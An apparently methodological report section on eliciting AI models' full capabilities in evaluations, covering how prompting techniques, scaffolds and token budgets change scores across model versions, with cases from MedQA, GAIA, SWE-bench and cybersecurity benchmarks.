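*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 96.0% on MedQA with a zero-shot prompt and none of Medprompt's techniques. Nori and colleagues also tested several techniques separately, running each three times. Putting five solved examples in the prompt significantly lowered the MedQA score, and across all their benchmarks, solved examples made little difference or did harm. They suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, but they could not check this because OpenAI hides the model's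 reasoning. Voting raised the score on every benchmark.

Asking for chain-of-thought was unnecessary because o1-preview reasons anyway, and OpenAI recommended against it. So Medprompt's examples had come to hurt performance, at least on MedQA, its instruction to reason was redundant, and its voting still helped. An evaluator who reused all of Medprompt would have measured only their combined effect, while dropping all of it on the assumption that reasoning models don't need prompt engineering would have lost the gain from voting.

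Describing the task in more detail also raised scores slightly. Telling the model to take as much time as it needed made it reason for longer and answer more accurately than telling it to hurry. So even a model that reasons without being told to can benefit from being told to take its time.

MedQA is a poor test of further gains in a model as strong as o1-preview, because some of its answer keys are wrong or ambiguous and 96% may be close to the highest score possible. A stronger model with a plain prompt doesn't always beat a weaker one with a good prompt. On the clinical knowledge questions in MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 95.8% and plain o1-preview scored 93.6%. Nori and colleagues estimate that running MedQA cost about $5 for a score of 88% (GPT-4o with solved examples), $50 for 92% (GPT-4o with Medprompt) and $500 for 96% (o1-preview with five votes per question). An evaluator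 with a fixed budget may have to choose between voting and trying other methods.

### Comparisons across several versions

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on the same programming tasks. Each task was to write a Python function that passed a set of tests. They ran each prompt three times and kept the 195 tasks for which they could extract code from every reply.

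Rudyk and colleagues found that few-shot prompting raised scores relative to zero-shot by about 10% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3% on GPT-4o. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score by 10% on Mistral-7B but lowered it by 4% on Mistral Large. In the Qwen family, the newer model benefited more from few-shot prompting, which lowered the score by 5.5% on Qwen2 and raised it by 2.4% on Qwen2.5. They conclude that the effect of a technique changes differently across versions in each family, and that developers should test techniques again whenever they adopt a new model.

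Their counts allow the same results to be expressed as numbers of tasks, with one task equal to about half a percentage point. The table gives the average gain over zero-shot across the three runs. "Contrastive" prompts combine solved examples, an instruction to reason, and examples of faulty reasoning.

| Family | Technique | Gain on older model | Gain on newer model | Change (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
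| GPT | Few-shot | +8.3 | +2.3 | −6.0 |
| GPT | Chain-of-thought | −1.0 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT | Contrastive | +6.7 | +7.7 | +1.0 |
| Mistral | Few-shot | +7.3 | +9.3 | +2.0 |
| Mistral | Chain-of-thought | +6.7 | −3.0 | −9.7 |
| Mistral | Contrastive | +4.3 | +9.7 | +5.3 |
| Qwen | Few-shot | −4.0 | +1.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen | Chain-of-thought | −2.3 | −1.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen | Contrastive | −3.7 | +4.7 | +8.3 |

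The changes in the table are small enough that they could be due to chance. Suppose switching from one prompt to another changes the outcome on 20 of the 195 tasks. If the technique has no real effect, each of those 20 is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the net gain has a standard error of √20, or about 4.5 tasks. Δ is the difference between two such gains, so its standard error is about 6.3 tasks. Under this assumption, none of the changes reaches two standard errors. Using three runs barely reduces the standard error, because each run has the same 195 tasks.

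Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o's results differed between two studies. Rudyk and colleagues were partly repeating a study by Khojah and colleagues, who had tested the same model on the same 195 tasks. GPT-4o scored 47.7% zero-shot and 51.6% few-shot in the earlier study, but 42.3% and 43.6% in the repeat. If the earlier gain of 3.9 points is right, few-shot prompting helped GPT-4o almost as much as the 4.3 points that Rudyk and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its benefit barely declined between the two models.

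The two Mistral models differ in size as well as age, which Rudyk and colleagues acknowledge is a problem. Mistral-7B has about 7 billion weights and Mistral Large about 123 billion, so a difference in results could come from either. All six models in the study are also old, and none is a reasoning model. The study supports retesting techniques on each new model, but its results are too noisy to show which techniques become less effective.

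Another of its results shows why an evaluator shouldn't rely on Δ alone. Telling the models to express all their reasoning in code lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 6.0 tasks and GPT-4o's by 2.7, so Δ is +3.3 even though both models did worse.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, claims that a prompt that helps one model can hurt a better one, which he calls the "prompting inversion". His prompt tells the model that it is a pure mathematical reasoning engine and forbids it to use outside common sense. On 100 school maths problems, GPT-4o got 97 right with this prompt and 93 with ordinary chain-of-thought. On 1,317 problems, a model that Khan calls GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the same prompt and 96.4% with chain-of-thought.

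This is weak evidence. Khan ran each prompt only once per problem. On GPT-4o, the strict prompt made four fewer errors than chain-of-thought. Even if it failed only on problems that chain-of-thought also failed, it would have won four problems and lost none, and two equally good prompts would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The difference on the second model, 79 errors against 48, is harder to attribute to chance. But Khan gives that model's name as gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, which is dated ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it's unclear which model he tested. Some of the examples are also flawed. One problem is to continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the natural answer is 17, which Khan marks as an error.

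The strict prompt also did no worse than the plain prompt on the second model, where both got 1,238 problems right. It had become redundant, in the sense used here, and looks harmful only when compared with chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought's gain over the plain prompt fell from 5 points on GPT-4o to 2.4 on the second model, but it removed about the same share of the plain prompt's errors, 5 of 12 on GPT-4o and 31 of 79 on the second model.

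### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known dispute over a new version concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI offered in March 2023 and June 2023 versions under the same product name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions the same tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. Their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the first release of their results, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the March and June versions. Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and other outlets repeated these figures.

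Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that a test containing only primes can't distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that always answers yes. They tested the model on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and with no factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version nearly always called these numbers prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. In their view, both versions were guessing, and the update had changed only which answer the model guessed.

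Chen and colleagues then revised their paper to include 500 composites. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. They also compared each version with and without the instruction to reason:

| Model | Version | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4 | June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
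| GPT-3.5 | June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

On questions asking whether a number is prime, the accuracy gain from chain-of-thought prompting fell by 24.3 points between the March and June versions of GPT-4 and rose by 16.7 points between those of GPT-3.5. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" before reasoning, while the June version reasoned first.

The inherited prompt asked the June version of GPT-4 to reason, but the model's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, so it had stopped reasoning. Neither that prompt nor the plain one could show what the model might have done with reasoning, so the gain of almost zero does not mean that the technique was redundant.

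The March version's 84% may also overstate how well it could test for primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that rejected only these and called every other number prime would score about 84% on the mixed set. If the March version worked this way, the revised result would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's, though this doesn't prove that it did. The instruction to reason may have led the model to do little more than check the last digit.

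A second task supports the view that behaviour changed more than ability. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Asked to count the happy numbers in a short interval using chain-of-thought, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. The chain-of-thought prompt added 56.6 points in March and 3.2 in June, so with the plain prompt the two versions scored about 27% and 32%. The newer version was slightly better with the plain prompt but far worse with the chain-of-thought prompt, because it no longer reasoned when asked to.

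Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model gains its abilities mainly in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, and that developers repeat only the cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out an ability or suppress it. In a later talk, they said the episode showed that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability. That is the most likely explanation, but neither side reported a prompt that made the June version reason and restored its score, which would have settled the matter.

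Narayanan and Kapoor also found a scoring problem of the kind described earlier. The June version had begun to add text around its code, and the scorer, which checked only whether a reply would run unedited, counted this as failure. The model therefore appeared to have become worse at programming.

### A low score on research judgement

A more recent case is harder to resolve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. In each of its 92 pairs of proposals, an experienced researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested in August, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near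 chance and one scored below it.

The newer models could have lost some ability, the test could have failed to elicit it, or the difference could be noise. Noise alone could account for much of the difference. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of 5.2 points and will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The true range is wider, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had preferences unrelated to the researchers' and to each other's, the top scorer would still reach about 60% on average, and a later model that scored 50% would be no worse at the task.

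Fable 5 probably did better than chance, though. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions. Its score also rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest.

There is good evidence that the test under-elicits some models. If Fable 5's 60% and 69% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. Baig and colleagues found that this was probably because the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the human judges, had been told not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

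Other experiments in *TASTE* suggest that a prompt can suit one model and not another. Adding the human judges' scoring guide raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of researchers' preferences to the guide raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48% to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Each of these differences is uncertain because there were so few pairs. Examples may mislead models by letting them simply look up which techniques a particular researcher had liked, as some did in their written justifications. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* asked about web search and argued that neither the models nor the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

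The below-chance score is the most interesting because a model that had lost all judgement would guess and score about 50%. If GPT-6.2 Astra stays well below 50% on new pairs, reversing its answers would give a score above chance, so its choices must carry some information about what researchers prefer. It could be applying the wrong standard, as the earlier models did with the research question. It could also have a shallow bias, such as favouring longer proposals when the researchers preferred shorter ones, which wouldn't be evidence about its judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the model as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. That fits the first explanation, though it's one commentator's impression.

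Testing more pairs would show how much of the drop is noise. Distinguishing a true 60% from guessing takes about 190 independent pairs. Distinguishing a 60% model from a 50% model takes about 390 pairs for each model, or fewer if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Running Fable 5 again alongside the newer models would show whether the test set-up had changed. To check for failed elicitation, an evaluator could remove the research question, vary the scoring guide and the reasoning effort, and confirm the best combination on held-out pairs. If the score recovers, the new models had the ability all along. If a wide search fails on the new models but an equally wide one still succeeds on the old model, the remaining explanation is lost ability, though fine-tuning might still bring it out.

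### Why old techniques stop working

Both Nori and colleagues and Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned in training to do what the older techniques asked for. This is well supported for o1-preview, since OpenAI trained it to reason before answering. It's less convincing for GPT-4o. In Rudyk and colleagues' data, chain-of-thought didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo either, so there was no earlier gain that training could have built into the newer model. The explanation also covers only why a technique would stop helping, and gives no obvious reason why a model that already reasons well would do worse after seeing solved examples.

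Khan proposes that prompts can do actual harm because newer models follow instructions too literally. In one example, a girl sells lemonade at $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. Told not to use common sense, the model declined to say whether this meant the price of a cup or Monday's total takings. Such failures are plausible, but Khan attributes only three errors on the 100-problem sample to excessive strictness. Other evidence points the opposite way. Chen and colleagues found that the June version of GPT-4 failed most of the simple formatting instructions that the March version had usually followed, and the models on TASTE ignored part of their scoring guide. Versions clearly differ in how they follow instructions, but these studies don't show that models are becoming steadily more literal.

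Changes to the interface are the easiest cause to check, because an evaluator can read the documentation and inspect the raw requests. When o1-preview came out, its interface fixed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and did not allow a custom system prompt. It also hid the model's reasoning. A test suite that assigned an expert role in the system prompt, set the temperature to zero and searched the reasoning for an answer would have needed to change all three. Such details can affect scores a lot. In ARC Prize's results, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when the interface preserved its hidden reasoning, although this was a change to the scaffold rather than the prompt.

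The conversation format can matter too. Many chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, and a newer version may use different ones. Rudyk and colleagues added such markers for Mistral-7B, as its documentation recommends, but not for Mistral Large. They didn't measure the effect separately, so the markers may also have contributed to the difference between the two models.

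Developers' prompting guides can save an evaluator some of this work. In its 2024 guide to its reasoning models, OpenAI advised against chain-of-thought prompts and warned that too much added material could lower performance. The five-shot result on MedQA is consistent with that warning. But developers write these guides for customers who want good results on ordinary tasks, while an evaluator wants the highest possible score on an unusual one. An evaluator should therefore use the guides to find prompts to try, but still test the techniques they advise against.

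### Retuning for a new version

An evaluator who receives a new version can start by listing everything in the inherited set-up that could affect the answers: the system prompt, the solved examples, the instruction to reason, any pre-written opening, the temperature, the number of votes and the answer format. The new version's documentation should show which of these the interface still accepts. A dozen trial requests will catch most of the problems that the documentation doesn't reveal, such as settings that the interface silently ignores. The evaluator can often find a substitute for an unavailable technique. For example, text from the system prompt can move into the user's message, and a demand for a marked final line can partly replace a pre-written opening. The evaluator should record any remaining loss, and ask the developer for direct access if the attackers being considered might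 have the weights.

Next, the evaluator runs each version on the tuning tasks, once with the plain prompt and once with the inherited one. These four scores give Δ. They also provide a check on the test itself, by showing whether the old version still gets its old score. The old version may not be available for long. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its older versions for only a few months, so evaluators should save full replies from every version while they can.

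If the inherited prompt has several parts, the evaluator should then remove them one at a time, which takes six more runs for a six-part prompt. An evaluator who did this with Medprompt on o1-preview would have kept the voting and dropped the examples. Parts can interact, though, so the trimmed prompt is worth testing as a whole.

Removing parts of the old prompt only shows what is wrong with it. The new version may respond to something that never helped its predecessor, so the evaluator should also write new prompts, after reading a sample of failed replies. A four-character reply to a question that calls for reasoning suggests a different fix than a correct answer to the wrong question. For a fair comparison between versions, the new one should get about as much tuning as the old one did. To estimate the new version's best performance, the evaluator should keep trying new prompts until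 they stop raising the score.

For the final results, the evaluator runs the best new prompt and the inherited prompt on the held-out tasks and reports both scores, whatever they are. The inherited prompt's score can be compared with earlier reports, and the new prompt's score is a better measure of the model's ability. Reporting both doesn't reintroduce the selection bias described earlier, because the evaluator chose the prompts before seeing any held-out results.

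Sometimes the new version still scores lower after all this. If the old version had reached a capability threshold, it is safer to assume that the new one can reach it too until someone explains the drop. Developers usually intend a new version to be more capable, and GPT-4's apparent decline in 2023 came at least partly from the choice of test numbers and from an instruction the newer version ignored.

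## Choosing the scaffold, tools and reasoning budget

Breaking into a network takes many steps and several tools, so testing whether a model can do it requires a suitable scaffold and enough time as well as a good prompt. A scaffold or token limit carried over from the old test suite can be a poor fit for the new version, just as an inherited prompt can.

### How a scaffold works

A language model only produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into actions. It starts by sending the model the task and a description of each tool, such as a command line or a web search. If the model calls a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the record of the session and sends the record back. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time. If the record outgrows the context window, the most text the model can read at once, the scaffold has to cut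 or summarise old material.

Starace (2026) compared three scaffold designs in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The simplest, ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), is a single loop in which the model thinks about what to do, uses a tool, reads the result and thinks again.

In the planner-actor-rater design, the same model plays three roles. The planner writes a short list of steps and cannot use tools. The actor follows the list with tools and submits an answer. The rater accepts the answer or rejects it with a short reason. After a rejection, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again.

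The planner-executor design has no such review. The planner writes one detailed plan, including the required answer format. The executor then starts from a fresh prompt and carries out the plan with tools.

### Three scaffolds on five models

Starace tested these designs on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times with each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 runs finished.

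A software fault caused 314 of the 348 runs that did not finish to fail. After some failed web requests, Anthropic's interface returned an error code that its own software library did not recognise, which ended the run. The fault affected only the three Anthropic models, and only with the two planning scaffolds. The table shows accuracy at Level 2 without the affected runs. The last two columns give the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold, first without those runs and then with them counted as failures.

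| Model | Single loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap, fault runs removed | Gap, fault runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 5.8 |

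The scaffold therefore changed Opus's score by 14 or 28 points, depending on how one treats the 43 of its 258 planner-actor-rater runs at Level 2 that were affected by the fault. Counting these runs as failures gives 14 points. Removing them gives 28, but this assumes that Opus would have solved those questions as often as the rest. The fault tended to appear in long runs, after the scaffold had cleared earlier web addresses from the record, so the affected questions were probably harder. If Opus would have succeeded in half of the affected runs, the gap is about 22 points.

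Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The prediction held within the Anthropic family at Level 1 with the fault runs removed, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It failed at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. A statistical test across all the data confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models, but not in the predicted direction.

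However, the single loop also had different tools from the planning scaffolds. It had a web browser that the model had to operate itself instead of a web search, and it had no text editor. Every comparison with the single loop therefore mixes the effect of the loop's design with the effect of its tools. Only the two planning scaffolds had the same tools. Between them, Opus's Level 2 scores differed by about 1 point and Sonnet's by 4, both within chance, while Haiku did 26 points better with the rater and Gemini did 11 points better without it. Much of Opus's 28-point difference may therefore come from the tools. It is also less certain that the prediction failed, because the weakest model depended most on the scaffold when the tools were equal, although Gemini's 11-point difference is still evidence against a simple rule.

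Starace also planned to leave reasoning on, but switched it off for every model to control costs. A model that reasons at length can plan without a separate planner, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on. The GAIA answers are public, so some models may have memorised a few.

At Level 2, the more structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls per question, with planner-actor-rater averaging 9 and planner-executor 6, compared with 22 for the single loop. In runs with a tool error, the single loop still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-executor. Gemini with the planner-executor scaffold was both the most accurate combination at Level 2 and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer.

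### Moving scores and stable rankings

Differences as large as those on GAIA also appear on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold. The scaffold had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Its developers could also spend more computation and write prompts for this benchmark, so the 29-point gap reflects elicitation as a whole rather than the scaffold alone.

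For this reason Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For January 2026 they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on the hacking benchmark Cybench. They think the gap was smaller on Cybench because far fewer people had tried to improve scores there. A small gap between a test result and the best public result can mean that nobody has tried very hard to improve the score, which is often the case for dangerous capabilities.

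*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, among models on the SWE-bench leaderboard with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Some of that is noise, since resubmitting the same model with the same scaffold gave a median range of 5.4 points.

Yet two other studies seem to suggest that scaffolds matter little. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to look for ways to rank agents with fewer tasks. In one experiment, Ndzomga chose tasks using the results of all scaffolds but one, then predicted how agents with the remaining scaffold would do on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true one, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the correct order. Predictions of the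 actual scores were much worse, explaining 65% of their variance, compared with 90% when the scaffold was not new.

The experiment ranks agents, each a model together with its scaffold, and shows that a subset of tasks can reproduce the full set's ranking under an unfamiliar scaffold. It is usually read as showing that model rankings are stable across scaffolds, but it doesn't test whether a model that wins under one scaffold also wins under another. In Starace's Level 2 results, with the fault runs removed, the leading model changed with the scaffold: GPT-5.5 led with the single loop, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-executor. Sonnet and Haiku came fourth and fifth every time, so changing the scaffold reordered only the models that were close together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise concludes that rankings of models alone are less reliable than they look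 if the scaffold's contribution is credited to the model.

The other study concerns safety scores, which measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models questions that test for bias, false beliefs, flattery and needless refusals. Across 60,112 scored answers, a ReAct loop and a scaffold in which a critic reviews each answer both lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points compared with asking the model directly. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate calls and then combines the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. Most of those calls did not include the multiple-choice options.

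ReAct had little effect because in about three quarters of the recorded runs the model answered in one go, much as it would have without a scaffold. The scaffold called the model again only if the model had used a tool (a calculator, a text search over the prompt or a scratchpad), and only 3,517 of 14,441 recorded ReAct runs contained a tool call. The average also combines large changes in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

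These findings are compatible. A scaffold matters most on tasks that a model can't do in a single reply, which include most of the dangerous ones. If a better scaffold raises every model's score by about 15 points, the models' order stays the same. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that model and scaffold effects on SWE-bench add up in nearly this way, though it fitted 16 parameters to only 20 scores, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. A stable order may be enough for choosing between two products, but a rule-out claim compares one model's score with a fixed danger level, and 15 more points can put the score above that level.

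### Early cases in cybersecurity

Three tests from 2024 showed how much a scaffold could lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capabilities. The models tested are now old, and the headline figures need some correction.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), released in April, is a set of security tests for language models. Some gave the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit or crash it. The model had to reply with only the input, without any reasoning, and could not try anything out. Meta concluded that none of the models did very well. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated the tests in June with a scaffold called Naptime. It let the model reason, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, and it checked automatically whether an attack had worked.

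GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows, mentioned earlier, came from a scaffold called Naptime. Repeated attempts cannot explain the rise, because with Meta's original prompt, Glazunov and Brand got 2% from one attempt and only 20% from twenty.

Google announced a rise from 24% to 76% on the tests of more advanced memory errors, but this overstates the effect of its scaffold, Naptime. The 24% was the best earlier score by any model. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 16%, and better crash detection alone raised that to 32%. The 76% counted a test as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded, and some of the programs contained an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw and used the same crash detection with and without Naptime, the scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 32% with one attempt and from 32% to 55% with 20.

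Their scaffold had its own elicitation problem. The prompt, taken from Meta, left out the fact that the buffer overflow tests required the model to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, the score of the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash over 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, and METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, published test results for it. The model did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR's initial scaffold predated o1-preview and had been holding it back, since a small amount of work on the scaffold raised performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended. A reader who saw only the comparison with older models could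 have mistaken o1-preview, a reasoning model, for a minor update.

The third case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 exercises, or 29%, and another team had solved 72 of 100 with specially built interactive tools. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) from the research group Palisade solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with a ReAct loop, a planning step and up to five attempts.

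These percentages are not directly comparable. The models differed, and Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 exercises that their agents couldn't do, mostly because the necessary web pages no longer existed. If the earlier team couldn't solve those either, its 72 successes amount to 85% of the remaining exercises. Turtayev's team also improved its agent using the same exercises on which it reports results. And when the team told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, the agent got nine right, some of which it may have remembered from training.

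The study itself provides a fairer comparison. With the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises in one attempt and 43 within ten attempts. That scaffold cut each tool's output to 500 characters, showed the model only its last five steps and stopped after ten steps, when some agents had found the flag but not yet submitted it. With a ReAct loop and these faults fixed, GPT-4o solved 78 within five attempts. Adding a planning step by o1-preview raised the total to 81. When the researchers undid their changes one at a time, they found that no single change accounted for the improvement. Going back to ten steps reduced the number solved by four, and going back to the old way of reading the model's commands reduced it by eight.

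### How success grows with the budget

An evaluator can spend a larger budget on more attempts, on longer attempts, or on more reasoning before each step.

If a model solves a task with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The score on a whole test suite usually grows more slowly, because the chance of success varies between tasks. On the corrected memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime scored 32% with one attempt. If it had a 32% chance on every test, it would have solved 98% of them within ten attempts. It solved 51%, so it could do some of the tests reliably and others almost never, and more attempts help only on the tests in between.

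Counting the best of many attempts makes sense when an attacker can recognise a success and can fail repeatedly without serious consequences. Both conditions hold for someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer, but an attacker breaking into a defended network may get only one attempt before an alarm goes off.

Longer attempts let a model explore, notice mistakes and recover from them, but until late 2025 they rarely helped much because models lost track of what they were doing. AISI and Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 steps per attempt (AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026). The newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones levelled off. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

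AISI found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens T, so that each doubling added about the same number of points b:

success(T) ≈ success(T₀) + b × log₂(T / T₀)

AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 41% with 200 million tokens. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a limit of 2 million would have saved a few dollars per task but missed most of this ability.

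AISI saw the same growth in longer attacks when it tested seven models on two simulations, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. An attacker with enough money could increase the token budget in the same way without any skill.

AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens in some of its tests. It explains that without this limit and its simple scaffold, recent models would succeed too often for the tests to measure differences between them. This setup is sensible for tracking progress, but the scores can't be used as an upper bound on what the models can do. Under the limit, for example, one recent model was 80% reliable on narrow hacking tasks that would take a human about 40 minutes. AISI found that with 50 million tokens, the model was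 equally reliable on tasks that would take a human about four hours.

Newer versions gain more from extra tokens, so reusing the old version's token limit hides more of the new version's ability than it did of the old one's. The effect varies by task, though, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Extra tokens also help more in some fields than others. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks, while on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI attributes the difference to models making better use of extra tokens when they can check their own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. A plateau would therefore be less surprising and somewhat more believable on a test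 of biological advice than on a hacking test.

Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before each reply. Its effect depends on the scaffold. In GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, going from low to maximum effort helped greatly with the standard scaffold but hardly at all with the provider's own features. An evaluator who changes scaffolds has to check the effort level again.

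### Recognising a curve that is still rising

One set of long runs is enough to plot the whole curve of tasks solved against token budget. If each run may use 50 million tokens, evaluators can see from the log which tasks the model had solved by 1 million, 2 million and so on. This works as long as the model doesn't pace itself to fit the limit.

The evaluator should plot success against the logarithm of the token budget, because logarithmic growth looks like a plateau on a linear scale. In AISI's illustration, going from 49 to 50 million tokens adds less than 0.2 points, but the next doubling adds as much as any earlier one.

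A flat stretch in the scores also has to be long enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. With 80 tasks and a true gain of 5 percentage points per doubling of the budget, the evaluator should expect four newly solved tasks at each doubling, and would see none about one time in fifty. With 20 tasks, the evaluator should expect one, and would see none more than one time in three. Scores on a small test suite can therefore appear to plateau when a larger budget would still raise them.

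The way unsuccessful runs ended also helps show whether the token limit was too low. If the model submitted a wrong answer or gave up in most of them, more tokens would probably change little. But if most were cut off at the limit, the score reflects the limit more than the model's capability. Reports should give the share of unsuccessful runs that reached the limit, because readers can't infer it from the score.

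Irregular has proposed choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. It falls as more attempts succeed, then rises again once extra tokens mainly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but it may be too small for a dangerous-capability test, because an attacker who needs to break into one particular network may be willing to pay ten times that cost. A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability should have a budget that covers what such an attacker could spend.

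### The order of work

Repairing faults comes first, because a broken tool can distort every later comparison. AISI's protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a search for egregious failures. The evaluator can run the new version on a few dozen tuning tasks with the inherited scaffold and read the transcripts. Typical faults are missing software, tool output that the scaffold cut short, commands it misread, transcripts too long for the context window, and runs that ended one step before the answer. Carrying out a known solution by hand with the same tools shows whether the task is possible.

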